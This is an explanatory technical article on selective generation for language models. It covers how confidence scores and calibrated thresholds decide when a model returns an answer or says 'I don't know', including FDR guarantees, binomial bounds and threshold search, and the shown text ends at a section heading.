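# Selective generation with one or two score thresholds: when a language model answers and when it declines

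## What is a selective generation rule, and what does it control?

Selective generation withholds a language model's answers when they are likely to be wrong. The model answers every question, a scoring function scores each answer, and the system shows the answer only if its score reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the user sees "I don't know". The method differs from an ordinary confidence filter in how the threshold is set. The person deploying the system chooses the highest error rate they will accept among the answers shown, and an algorithm uses a set of questions with known answers to find a threshold that keeps errors within that limit. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) developed this method for language models, following earlier work on classifiers.

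In their experiments, Lee and colleagues asked Alpaca-7B, a small open language model, who plays Draco Malfoy in the Harry Potter films. It answered with a sentence that correctly named Tom Felton. We write x for the question and G(x) for the generated answer. The generator G is the language model together with a fixed way of turning its probabilities into text. Lee and colleagues take the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) at each step, so the same question always yields the same answer. The scoring function f gives the question and answer a number, f(x, G(x)), and a higher number means more confidence that the answer is right. An obvious choice for f is the probability the model assigned to its own sentence.

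A selection function s turns the score into a yes or a no. The simplest one, the single-threshold rule, compares one score with one threshold τ:

s(x) = 1 if f(x, G(x)) ≥ τ, and s(x) = 0 otherwise.

The selective generator S is the model and the rule taken together:

S(x) = G(x) if s(x) = 1, and S(x) = "I don't know" if s(x) = 0.

Lee and colleagues also use a bi-threshold rule, which returns an answer only if each of two scores reaches its own cut-off. The definitions below apply to both the single-threshold and bi-threshold rules.

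A selective generation rule acts after the model has finished writing and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, list this as an advantage of their own abstention method, which needs prompting and a small calibration set but no fine-tuning. The rule can therefore be used with a commercial model whose weights the user can't see, as Lee and colleagues did with GPT-3.5-Turbo. However, the rule can only withhold answers, not correct them.

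An alternative is to train the model itself to say "I don't know". *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares this, on the open model Qwen3-14B, with a selector, a separately trained scorer that judges the unchanged model's answers. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, the selector answered 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of its answers were wrong. A filter built on the original model's own confidence answered 20.2%, and 23.0% of its answers were wrong. Retraining the answering model by reinforcement learning brought no consistent gain, but this is weak evidence against retraining in general, since the reinforcement-learning runs used 504 questions and the selector used 2,000. On a different question set, NQ-Open, the selector scored worse than a system that never answers.

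A selective generator decides once per question, after the model has written a complete answer, whether to return it. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) instead describes a system that can give up at any token while the model is still writing.

### Errors among the answers given

The quantity under control is the false discovery rate (FDR), the probability that an answer is wrong given that the system returned it:

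FDR = P( G(x) is wrong | S(x) ≠ "I don't know" ).

Selection efficiency, which is weighed against the FDR, is the share of questions that get an answer, or P( S(x) ≠ "I don't know" ). The names vary between papers. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses the terms selective risk and coverage, and both remain common. If a system gives C right answers and E wrong ones to a list of N questions, the observed FDR is E/(C + E) and the selection efficiency is (C + E)/N. If the system answers no questions, its efficiency is zero and its FDR is undefined, because C + E = 0.

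The FDR differs from the error rate over all questions, E/N, which counts every "I don't know" as harmless. If a system receives 100 questions, answers ten and gets five of those wrong, its error rate over all questions is 5%, but half of its answers are wrong. The error rate over all questions equals the FDR multiplied by the selection efficiency, so a system can lower it just by answering fewer questions. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues control this rate, which is a sensible target for an operator worried about the total number of false answers sent out. Someone looking at a particular batch of answers needs the FDR. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) also favors the FDR, arguing that better average accuracy after filtering is not enough and that a practical system should offer a stated reliability for the answers it returns.

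The difference also matters for the mathematics, as an example with ten answers shows. The table lists the answers from highest to lowest score, and each row gives the result of setting the threshold at that row's score.

| Score | Answer | Answers returned | Wrong among them | FDR | Wrong as share of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | right | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
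| 0.85 | right | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | wrong | 4 | 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 0.70 | right | 5 | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.60 | right | 6 | 1 | 17% | 10% |
| 0.50 | wrong | 7 | 2 | 29% | 20% |
| 0.40 | right | 8 | 2 | 25% | 20% |
| 0.30 | wrong | 9 | 3 | 33% | 30% |
| 0.20 | wrong | 10 | 4 | 40% | 40% |

With no threshold, four of the ten answers are wrong. A threshold of 0.60 leaves six answers, one of them wrong, for an FDR of 17%. Raising the threshold to 0.80 removes two right answers but keeps the wrong one, which scored 0.80, so the FDR rises to 25%. The wrong answer is removed only at 0.85, which leaves three answers and no errors. Raising the threshold can therefore raise the FDR. It cannot raise the error rate over all questions, shown in the last column, because a stricter threshold never adds wrong answers and the total stays fixed at ten.

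Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain the zigzag with a running tally in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, where they call the FDR the selection-conditioned error rate. Suppose the user accepts an FDR of up to 20%. Each right answer returned lowers the tally by 0.2 and each wrong one raises it by 0.8, so the FDR is within the limit exactly when the tally is zero or less. At a threshold of 0.60, five right answers and one wrong answer give a tally of −0.2, which is within the limit. At 0.80, three right and one wrong give +0.2, which is over it. At 0.85 the tally is within the limit again. An algorithm therefore can't assume that every threshold stricter than an acceptable one is also acceptable.

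A better score would remove part of the problem. Lee and colleagues prove that, over the whole population of questions, the FDR never rises with the threshold if the score is perfectly calibrated, meaning that exactly 70% of answers with a score of 0.7 are right, and likewise for every other value. In a sample of ten questions, the FDR would still sometimes rise with the threshold by chance.

### What the guarantee promises

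Ten answers are also weak evidence about the next thousand. All three answers above the 0.85 cut-off were right, but that would happen one time in eight even if half of all answers above that cut-off were wrong. A rule with a guarantee has to allow for this kind of luck.

The algorithm works on a calibration set: held-out questions, with the model's answers and a label on each saying whether the answer is right. The user supplies two numbers. The target level ε is the highest FDR they accept. The failure probability δ is the chance they accept that the guarantee fails, because the calibration set happened to be a flattering one. The algorithm then offers a PAC guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct":

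P( FDR(S_Z) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here Z is the calibration set and S_Z is the selective generator the algorithm builds from it. The inner probability, the FDR, is over new questions with the threshold fixed, and the outer P is over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn. Lee and colleagues use ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.02 unless they state otherwise. With these values, if a hundred teams each gathered their own calibration set from the same source and ran the same algorithm, on average no more than two should end up with a system that gets over a quarter of its returned answers wrong.

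None of those teams can tell from its calibration data whether it is one of the unlucky two. The guarantee also does not apply to a particular answer, or to answers on a particular subject. A system with an overall FDR of 10% could be wrong in half its answers about medieval history if it gets few questions on that subject. The argument is valid only if the calibration questions and the future questions come independently from the same source.

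Some methods give a weaker guarantee. The basic procedure of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues keeps the error rate at or below the target only on average over calibration sets, so one set may produce a system with an error rate well above the target if others produce systems below it. They also provide variants with high-probability guarantees, which a user who will calibrate once and then deploy has good reason to prefer.

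A system can keep its FDR below almost any ε by answering very few questions, so Lee and colleagues look for the selective generator with the highest selection efficiency among those that satisfy the guarantee. If wrong answers score as high as right ones, no threshold will bring the FDR down to a target such as 5%. Their algorithm then reports the lowest FDR bound it could achieve, so the user knows that it could not meet the target.

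### From the reject option to language models

The idea is much older than language models. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) traces it to two papers by Chow, from 1957 and 1970. The later one, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, describes the best possible rejection rule for a pattern recognition system and derives a general relation between the system's error rate and its rejection rate. Under Chow's reject option, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) restates it, the system should abstain whenever the expected loss from predicting exceeds the loss from abstaining. If a mistake has a loss of 1 and a refusal has a loss of 0.2, the system should predict only when the chance of a mistake is below 0.2.

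The penalty for a refusal can be hard to set, and Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. The alternative is to set a target error rate for accepted predictions and accept as many as that target allows. Selective generation inherited this second formulation. Franc and colleagues prove that, when the true probabilities are known, both formulations lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts a prediction if its chance of being wrong is below a threshold, rejects it if the chance is above, and, where needed, accepts cases exactly at the threshold with a fixed probability. This result supports threshold rules, but only for a score that ranks answers by their true chance of being wrong. It also implies that, with a target of 20%, the best rule may return an answer that has a 30% chance of being wrong, because safer answers lower the average.

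El-Yaniv and Wiener introduced the term "selective classification", defined coverage, and defined risk as the average loss on accepted samples. They studied the noise-free case, in which one of the candidate classifiers labels everything correctly. In this case, a learner can avoid all mistakes by refusing every input on which the candidates that fit the training data disagree. If the number of candidates is finite, the share of refused inputs shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. This limit on refusals can fail when there are infinitely many candidates. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case with linear classifiers in which a learner must refuse every input to guarantee zero errors.

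Geifman and El-Yaniv gave up the demand for perfection. They took a neural network that somebody had already trained, along with any score that ranks its predictions, and set a threshold so that the error rate among accepted predictions stays below a chosen level with high probability. They suspected that training the classifier and the rejection rule together would do better, and treated the fixed classifier as a first step. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could guarantee an error rate of 2% with 99.9% confidence while still classifying almost 60% of the test images. (An error here means that the right label was missing from the network's five best guesses.)

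An image classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so checking its prediction only requires comparing it with the correct label. A language model can word a correct answer in many ways, so Lee and colleagues had to replace this exact match with a test of meaning before they could apply the threshold method to text. Code poses a similar problem, since two programs that look nothing alike may do the same job. Jeong, Kim and Park (2026), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Large Code Models with Selective Generation*, address this by generating unit tests automatically and running the code against them.

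## Which scores can decide whether to answer, and what makes a score useful?

A threshold algorithm can work with any scoring function, including a poor one. With a poor score, however, the system must withhold many right answers to remove the wrong ones, or it finds no threshold that meets the target. The choice of score therefore largely determines how many questions the system answers.

### Conditional probability and self-consistency

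Lee and colleagues take as their first score the conditional probability of the answer, which is the product of its token probabilities:

f₁(x, G(x)) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁),

where y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the generated answer G(x). If an answer has four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9, its score is 0.62.

No factor is larger than 1, so an extra token can never raise the score. Four tokens at 0.9 each give 0.66, and twelve give 0.28. This is awkward for Lee and colleagues, who prompt their models to answer in full sentences. In "The actor who plays Draco Malfoy is Tom Felton", most of the words repeat the question and give little evidence of whether the model has the right actor, but each adds a factor to the product. A model may also spread its probability over many wordings of the same fact. Each wording then gets a low score, even if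 nearly all of them name Tom Felton.

The self-consistency score avoids both problems by comparing answers with each other. The system asks the same question K more times with different random seeds. An entailment model then compares each sampled answer with the generated one. This is a classifier that takes two passages, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The sampled answer aₖ is the premise and the generated answer is the hypothesis:

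f₂(x, G(x)) = (1/K) × Σₖ [1 − P(aₖ contradicts G(x))].

Suppose the model answers that a film came out in 2008, and K is 5. Four samples agree and one gives 2010. If the entailment model's contradiction probabilities are 0.02, 0.05, 0.03, 0.10 and 0.90, the five terms are 0.98, 0.95, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.10, and the score is their average, 0.78.

The formula counts the absence of contradiction, which is weaker than agreement. A sample that only names the film's lead actor neither supports nor contradicts the year 2008, so it adds almost a full point to the sum. Vague samples can therefore raise the score of a wrong answer.

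Self-consistency needs no access to token probabilities, but it requires K extra answers and K runs of the entailment model per question. It also gives a high score to any mistake the model repeats in every sample. Terven and colleagues point out this weakness in methods based on agreement and cite the TruthfulQA benchmark as evidence that models can reproduce familiar human misconceptions. Lee and colleagues took the self-consistency score from SelfCheckGPT, a hallucination detector, because conditional probability is known to be poorly calibrated. Which of the two scores results in more answers depends on the question set.

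### Semantic entropy, stated confidence and trained scores

Semantic entropy also starts from repeated samples. It groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. In its simplest version, it equals −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of samples in group j. Ten samples that all mean the same thing give 0, a split of eight and two gives 0.50, and five groups of two give 1.61. Because semantic entropy measures uncertainty, a higher value means less confidence, and a threshold rule has to use its negative.

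Semantic entropy is calculated for the question, so it is the same whichever answer the system returns. If ten samples split eight to two between two answers, the entropy is 0.50 for both. If those answers contradict each other, the self-consistency score would be about 0.8 for the majority answer and 0.2 for the minority one. Semantic entropy is meant to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. Like self-consistency, it misses errors that repeat across samples.

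An option that takes less computation is to ask the model how confident it is and use the number it gives. Terven and colleagues review earlier work on this stated confidence. Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuning can teach a model to give useful probabilities in words. Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence is often too high and that the benefit of asking for it in different ways varies.

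Kadavath and colleagues studied a score called P(True). The system shows the model a question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct, instead of asking for a number. It then takes the model's raw scores for the tokens "True" and "False". If z is the score for "True" minus the score for "False", then P(True) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For example, a difference of 2 gives 0.88.

The model can also be a starting point for a scorer trained to predict correctness. Terven and colleagues had Qwen3-14B write four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and graded all 8,000 by exact match with the reference answers. They then trained a selector, a small set of additional weights, to predict the grade from the question and answer alone.

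One way to compare scores is by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An uninformative score has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The ten-answer example above has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUC is 0.83.

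On 1,784 TriviaQA answers, P(True) had an AUC of 0.779 and the trained selector had 0.852. On 349 answers to NQ-Open questions, which the selector had not trained on, P(True) had 0.648 and the selector had 0.787. Terven and colleagues did not test semantic entropy, self-consistency or stated confidence, so their results don't show how the selector compares with those scores.

### Ranking is not calibration

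The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while calibration, as defined earlier, depends on their values. Halving every score in the ten-answer example leaves the AUC at 0.83, and a threshold of 0.30 now returns the same six answers that 0.60 returned before. But the halved scores are worse as probabilities. Their average squared difference from the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), called the Brier score, rises from 0.17 to 0.27.

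A calibrated score can still be useless for deciding which answers to return. If a model gets 60% of its answers right, a score of 0.6 for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold on that score will return either all of the answers or none of them.

Terven and colleagues changed one of the two properties without changing the other. They recalibrated P(True) by replacing z with αz + β, choosing α and β on 500 held-out questions. On TriviaQA, the Brier score fell from 0.314 to 0.189 and the AUC stayed at 0.779. Averaged over two cut-offs fixed in advance, 0.65 and 0.85, the filter returned 71.0% of answers before recalibration, and 35.7% of those were wrong. After recalibration, it returned 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong, as reported earlier. Recalibration kept the answers in the same order, but fewer of them scored above the cut-offs.

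Selective generation searches for its threshold, so after a rescaling like this one it would choose a different number that cuts the list at the same place. It can give more answers at the same FDR only if the score puts them in a better order.

More labels help only if the scorer can use them to change how it ranks answers. As a control, Terven and colleagues rescaled P(True) using the selector's 8,000 training labels, and the AUC stayed at 0.779. The selector did better because it could learn from the text of the question and the answer.

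*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) makes the same argument for classifiers in general, with two qualifications. Histogram binning, a calibration method that gives all answers in a range the same score, removes the order within each range and can make selection worse. Temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, can change the order of inputs if there are three or more options. In the paper's example, two inputs have top probabilities of 0.576 and 0.512 at temperature 1, and 0.411 and 0.428 at temperature 3. Such swaps require a rare combination of scores, so the effect on selection is small.

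### When a stricter threshold lowers the FDR

Calibration does have one consequence for selection, already mentioned: with a perfectly calibrated score, the FDR never rises with the threshold. This is Lee and colleagues' Lemma 4. In symbols, perfect calibration means that

P( G(x) is right | f(x, G(x)) = t ) = t for every t.

The proof looks at the share of right answers among those returned, A(τ) = 1 − FDR. Let h(t) be the density of answers with score t. Because a share t of the answers at score t is right,

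A(τ) = ∫ t h(t) dt / ∫ h(t) dt, with both integrals running from τ to 1.

This is the average score of the returned answers. All of them score at least τ, so their average is at least τ too. Raising the threshold slightly removes the answers that score about τ. Since these are at or below the average, the average of the remaining answers cannot fall. In terms of the derivative,

A′(τ) = h(τ) × [A(τ) − τ] / ∫ h(t) dt ≥ 0.

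(Lee and colleagues write "> 0" in the last step, but the derivative is zero wherever no answers have score τ. The lemma needs only "≥ 0".)

The step A(τ) ≥ τ also implies that the error rate is bounded by FDR ≤ 1 − τ. With a perfectly calibrated score, a user who accepts an FDR of 25% could therefore set the threshold at 0.75 without searching for one, but this would usually be stricter than necessary. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the FDR at threshold τ is (1 − τ)/2, so a threshold of 0.5 already achieves 25%. The model then returns half of its answers, instead of the quarter it would return at 0.75.

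Lee and colleagues present the lemma as a condition for controlling the FDR at any level, but this holds only if some answers score high enough. With the constant score of 0.6, the FDR is 40% at every threshold that returns any answers, so no algorithm can lower it to 25%.

A stricter threshold never raises the FDR if r(t), the chance that an answer with score t is right, never falls as t rises. The score does not have to be calibrated. The derivative then contains A(τ) − r(τ) in place of A(τ) − τ, and this difference cannot be negative because every returned answer is at least as likely to be right as one at the threshold. However, without calibration the FDR can exceed 1 − τ. For example, if every score is twice as high as it should be, so that r(t) = t/2, then between 50% and 55% of the answers returned at a threshold of 0.9 are wrong.

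Problems arise when r(t) decreases over some range of scores. Suppose a third of the answers get low scores and 40% of these are right, a third get middling scores and 90% are right, and a third get high scores and 60% are right. This could happen if the model repeats popular misconceptions with high probability. Returning every answer gives an FDR of 37%. A threshold that removes the low scores lowers it to 25%, but a stricter one that also removes the middling scores raises it to 40%. If the target is 20%, no threshold meets it, although the middle group on its own has an error rate of only 10%. A search that tries a stricter threshold whenever the error rate is too high would go from 25% to 40%.

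Rescaling cannot fix this score, because the unreliable group would still rank highest. With a different score that ranked the middle group first, the model could return a third of the answers with an FDR of 10%.

### The distance from a perfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot measure how much a better ranking of the answers could improve accuracy. They compare the real ranking with an ideal one that places every right answer above every wrong one. If a share a of all answers is right, the ideal ranking gives no errors until the selection efficiency c reaches a. Beyond that, only wrong answers are left to add, and the FDR is 1 − a/c. The selective-classification gap is the difference in accuracy between the two rankings at the same efficiency.

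In the ten-answer example, a is 0.6. A perfect ordering would return six answers with no errors, while the real score returns six with one error, a gap of 17 percentage points in error rate. At seven answers, the perfect ordering has one error and the real score has two, a gap of 14 points.

Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to five sources:

- noise in the data, which makes some answers impossible to predict
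- a model too weak to learn the task
- a score that ranks answers in the wrong order
- chance variation in a finite test set
- practical faults, such as incomplete training or a change in the data

They also state that the five terms add up to at least the gap, but this bound, as printed, fails in a simple case. Suppose a classifier always predicts "yes", and "yes" has a 20% chance of being right for every input. At an efficiency of 20%, a perfect ordering would make no errors, while any real score would leave 80% errors, so the gap is 0.8. The terms for noise, model weakness and ranking add up to only 0.2, because the formula for model weakness is zero whenever the classifier predicts "yes". The five terms are still useful for diagnosis, and the argument about rescaling does not depend on the bound.

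Most of their experiments use images. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, they trained networks of three sizes and compared several scores. Temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most.

They also trained a small network to predict a classifier's mistakes from its internal features. If this network predicts mistakes better than the classifier's own score, the features contain information missing from the score that could improve the order. On the easier CIFAR-10 there was little to gain. On CIFAR-100 the network beat the ordinary confidence score by a wide margin, with or without temperature scaling, but added almost nothing to the five-network average. This supports training a separate scorer, as Terven and colleagues did, when a single model's confidence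 is the only score available.

A smaller test gave multiple-choice questions to the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of the language model Gemma 3, using the probability of the first answer token as the score. Averaged over all levels of efficiency, the gap on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.107 for the smaller model and 0.082 for the larger one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it was 0.114 and 0.091. Five fine-tuned copies of the smaller model together ranked answers better than one copy did, and temperature scaling again did not help.

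The smaller model's gap on MMLU was 0.018 for the easiest quarter of questions and 0.316 for the noisiest quarter. Rabanser and Papernot attribute this difference to noise in the data. But they sorted the questions by how much people and language models agreed on them, so the noisiest quarter may also include questions that were just hard for the model. Multiple-choice questions avoid the length and wording problems of full-sentence answers, and Rabanser and Papernot leave free-form text to future work.

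### Teaching the model to abstain

Terven and colleagues use one scoring rule to compare their selector with a learned abstention policy, in which the model is retrained to write "I don't know" itself. For a requested confidence τ, a right answer scores 1 − τ points, a wrong answer loses τ points, and "I don't know" scores zero. At τ = 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85, so answering scores better than declining on average only if the chance of being right is above 85%.

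They trained four versions of the policy by reinforcement learning, three times each. In each round, the model wrote eight responses to a question, and training raised the probability of responses that received a higher reward than the others in their comparison group. Versions A and B used one value of τ per question and differed in the size of the comparison group. Version C used three values of τ per question. Version D used the same prompts as C, but the penalty for a mistake was always 0.75, whatever the prompt requested. The table gives averages over τ = 0.65 and τ = 0.85, neither of which was used in training.

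| Method | Average reward, TriviaQA | Selection efficiency | FDR | Average reward, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, told τ in the prompt | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 |
| Policy A: groups of four, one τ | −0.009 | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.038 |
| Policy B: groups of eight, one τ | −0.001 | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.036 |
| Policy C: groups of eight, three values of τ | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 |
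| Policy D: as C, fixed penalty | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.077 |
| Calibrated P(True) filter | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
| Calibrated selector | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |
| Never answering | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0 |

All four policies did far better than the untrained model, but on TriviaQA none earned as much as the P(True) filter. The selector's advantage over that filter was 0.018 (99% interval 0.010 to 0.026) and appeared in all three training runs. The differences between the policies were less stable. Policy C beat policy D by 0.036 on average but did worse in one of the three runs, and the interval for the difference includes zero.

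The policies' answer rates also barely changed with the requested confidence. When τ rose from 0.65 to 0.85, policy C answered only 2.0 percentage points fewer questions, while the selector's share of questions answered fell from about 41% to 20.9%. A user who wants to meet a particular FDR target needs to be able to adjust how many questions are answered, and a numerical score allows this without further training.

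One possible reason is how the reward works. If all the responses in a group are answers, the requested τ lowers every reward by the same amount. Training compares each response with the rest of its group, so that amount cancels and the model learns nothing about how heavily mistakes are penalized. It can learn this only from groups that mix answers with "I don't know". Terven and colleagues do not claim that this explains their results, and they note that other researchers have trained abstention successfully with a different setup.

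The selector's averages combine two cut-offs with different results. At 0.65, the selector and the P(True) filter each answered about 40% of TriviaQA questions, but 16.2% of the selector's answers were wrong, compared with 23.0% of the filter's. This is the clearest evidence that the selector ranks answers better. At 0.85, the filter returned only two answers out of 2,000, so most of the selector's lead in efficiency comes from a cut-off that almost no calibrated P(True) score could reach.

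The grading is another weak point because the selector learned from exact-match grades and could partly be predicting which answers exact match accepts. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses, with ChatGPT proposing labels and one person checking them, and found 40 right answers that exact match had marked wrong. Correcting these labels left the selector's TriviaQA advantage at 0.018, but the review covered only a small part of the test data.

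On NQ-Open, every method did worse than never answering. Both scores still used their calibration from TriviaQA. If the selector's calibration had carried over, at most 35% of its answers at a cut-off of 0.65 would have been wrong, but 45.7% were.

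## How is a single threshold set to keep wrong answers below a target?

Suppose every answer in the calibration set is labeled right or wrong. The simplest way to set a threshold is to compute the observed error rate at each candidate threshold and choose the most permissive one whose rate is at most ε. A system built this way tends to make more errors than the user accepted.

One cause is that each rate is calculated from a small number of answers. If a threshold has a true FDR of 10% and 20 calibration answers pass it, there is a 39% chance that at most one of them is wrong, which gives an observed rate of 5% or less. Searching over thresholds makes the problem worse, because some will look better than they are by luck, and choosing a threshold for its low observed rate will tend to pick those.

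In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) measured the effect with language-model judges that predict which of two responses people prefer. They set a threshold so that the observed error rate was 10%, then measured the error rate on new comparisons. Averaged over 1,000 random splits of the data, it was above 10% in all twelve combinations of four models and three benchmarks. The excess was at most 0.3 percentage points in nine of these, but Qwen2.5-14B's error rate reached 12.4% on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat responses.

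### The binomial upper bound

A safer rule compares ε with a pessimistic estimate of the error rate. Let n be the number of calibration answers that pass a threshold and k the number of wrong ones among them. The binomial upper bound is the largest error rate b at which k or fewer errors would still occur with probability at least δ. If at least one accepted answer is right, b is the solution of

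Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n. The left side is the chance of k or fewer errors if each answer is wrong with probability b. It falls as b rises, so a computer can find the solution by repeatedly halving an interval.

With no errors, only the first term remains. The equation becomes (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, so

b = 1 − δ^(1/n).

At δ = 0.05, the bound is 5.03% for 58 accepted answers with no errors and 4.95% for 59. Certifying ε = 0.05 at a single threshold fixed in advance therefore requires at least 59 accepted answers if all are right, 93 if one is wrong, and 124 if two are wrong.

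The bound depends on the number of answers as well as the share of errors. In the ten-answer example, the three answers above the 0.85 cut-off were all correct, which gives a bound of 63%. The six answers at a cut-off of 0.60 included one error, yet their bound is slightly lower, at 58%.

The bound is simple to justify if the user fixes the threshold before looking at the calibration data. Each calibration answer is then declined, accepted and right, or accepted and wrong. Given that n answers are accepted, the number of wrong ones, k, follows a binomial distribution whose error probability is the true FDR. The bound is too low only if k is unusually small for that FDR, which happens with probability at most δ. Geifman and El-Yaniv call it the tightest possible numerical bound in this setting.

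Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler formula, k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), but it is never lower than the binomial bound. The difference is largest when errors are rare. If the sample contains no errors, certifying an error rate of at most 5% takes 600 answers with Hoeffding's formula and 59 with the binomial bound. With 100 errors among 1,000 answers, the Hoeffding bound is 13.9% and the binomial bound is about 12%.

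### The binary search

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, tests only a few of the possible thresholds. For a calibration set of N answers, it works as follows:

1. Sort the answers by score.
2. Use the score of the middle answer as the threshold, which accepts about half of them.
3. Count the accepted answers and the errors among them, and compute the binomial upper bound with δ/⌈log₂ N⌉ in place of δ. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
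4. If the bound is below ε, move to a lower threshold, halfway through the part of the list still in play. Otherwise, move to a higher one in the same way.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until ⌈log₂ N⌉ thresholds have had their turn, then return the last one together with its bound.

The algorithm divides δ among its tests because each test adds another chance of a misleading bound. With N = 1,000 there are 10 steps, and at δ = 0.05 each gets 0.005. If each bound fails with probability at most 0.005, the chance that any of the ten fails is at most 0.05. A later section covers whether this reasoning still holds when the data determine which thresholds the search visits. The smaller share makes each test stricter, so certifying ε = 0.05 takes 104 error-free answers instead of 59, or 146 answers if one is wrong.

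The required number of error-free answers grows slowly with the number of thresholds tested. Dividing δ equally among 100 thresholds raises it to 149, and dividing δ among 1,000 raises it to 194.

The table shows an invented run with N = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05. The fourth column gives the largest number of errors that would still pass the test.

| Step | Answers accepted | Wrong among them | Most errors allowed | Result |
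|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 40 | 12 | fail, raise threshold |
| 2 | 250 | 10 | 4 | fail, raise threshold |
| 3 | 125 | 0 | 0 | pass, lower threshold |
| 4 | 187 | 3 | 2 | fail, raise threshold |
| 5 | 156 | 1 | 1 | pass, lower threshold |
| 6 | 171 | 2 | 1 | fail, raise threshold |
| 7 | 163 | 1 | 1 | pass, lower threshold |
| 8 | 167 | 2 | 1 | fail, raise threshold |
| 9 | 165 | 1 | 1 | pass, lower threshold |
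| 10 | 166 | 1 | 1 | pass, return |

The second threshold fails although its observed error rate of 4% is below the target. The fourth also fails, with an observed error rate of 1.6%. The search ends with a threshold that accepts 166 answers, one of them wrong, and has a bound of 4.4%.

The search can miss a better threshold because the FDR does not always fall as the threshold rises. After the failure at 187 answers, the search tests only stricter thresholds. If the next 33 answers down the list were all correct, a threshold accepting 220 answers with three errors would pass, but the search would never test it, and the system would decline more questions than necessary.

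Lee and colleagues use the same procedure for text and call it SGen-Sup. They label each answer by whether it entails the reference answer, instead of whether a predicted class matches the correct one. They labelled 4,595 answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and 7,374 from Alpaca-7B and used 80% of each set for calibration, so the procedure takes 12 steps for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 13 for Alpaca-7B. They set ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.02, so 23 error-free answers are enough to pass a step for either model.

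Lee and colleagues report that the fully supervised method has a selection efficiency of 75% with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 30% with Alpaca-7B. The calibration sets were large for such a loose target, so the low figure for Alpaca-7B is probably due more to the model's accuracy and the ranking of its answers than to a shortage of labels.

### When no threshold meets the target

If every test fails, the search keeps raising the threshold. With N = 1,000, it accepts 500 answers, then 250, 125, 63 and so on, until it accepts only the highest-scoring answer. If that answer is right, the bound on the error rate is 99.5% at this step's share of δ; if it is wrong, the bound is 100%. SGen-Sup still returns this threshold, so the user has to compare the bound with ε to see that the algorithm did not certify the target.

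The returned bound may also be much higher than one the search found earlier. Suppose the 63 highest-scoring answers are all correct, but the top 125 include two errors. The threshold that accepts 63 answers has a bound of 8.1%, which fails a 5% target. The search then moves to stricter thresholds, which accept fewer answers, and returns a bound of 99.5%. A user willing to relax the target to 8.1% could not tell from the output that this was possible.

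Lee and colleagues' semi-supervised algorithms, which use answers with and without human labels, avoid this problem. They record the lowest bound found so far and its threshold, and return both if no tested threshold meets the target.

Returning the last threshold tested can cause a smaller problem even when the target can be met. Suppose N = 1,000, the first nine tests pass, and the tenth fails. The algorithm returns the threshold that failed, which accepts 999 answers, instead of the last one that passed, which accepts 998. Returning the last threshold that passed would fix this without another test, because Geifman and El-Yaniv's theorem covers all the tested bounds at once.

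### From ImageNet to language models

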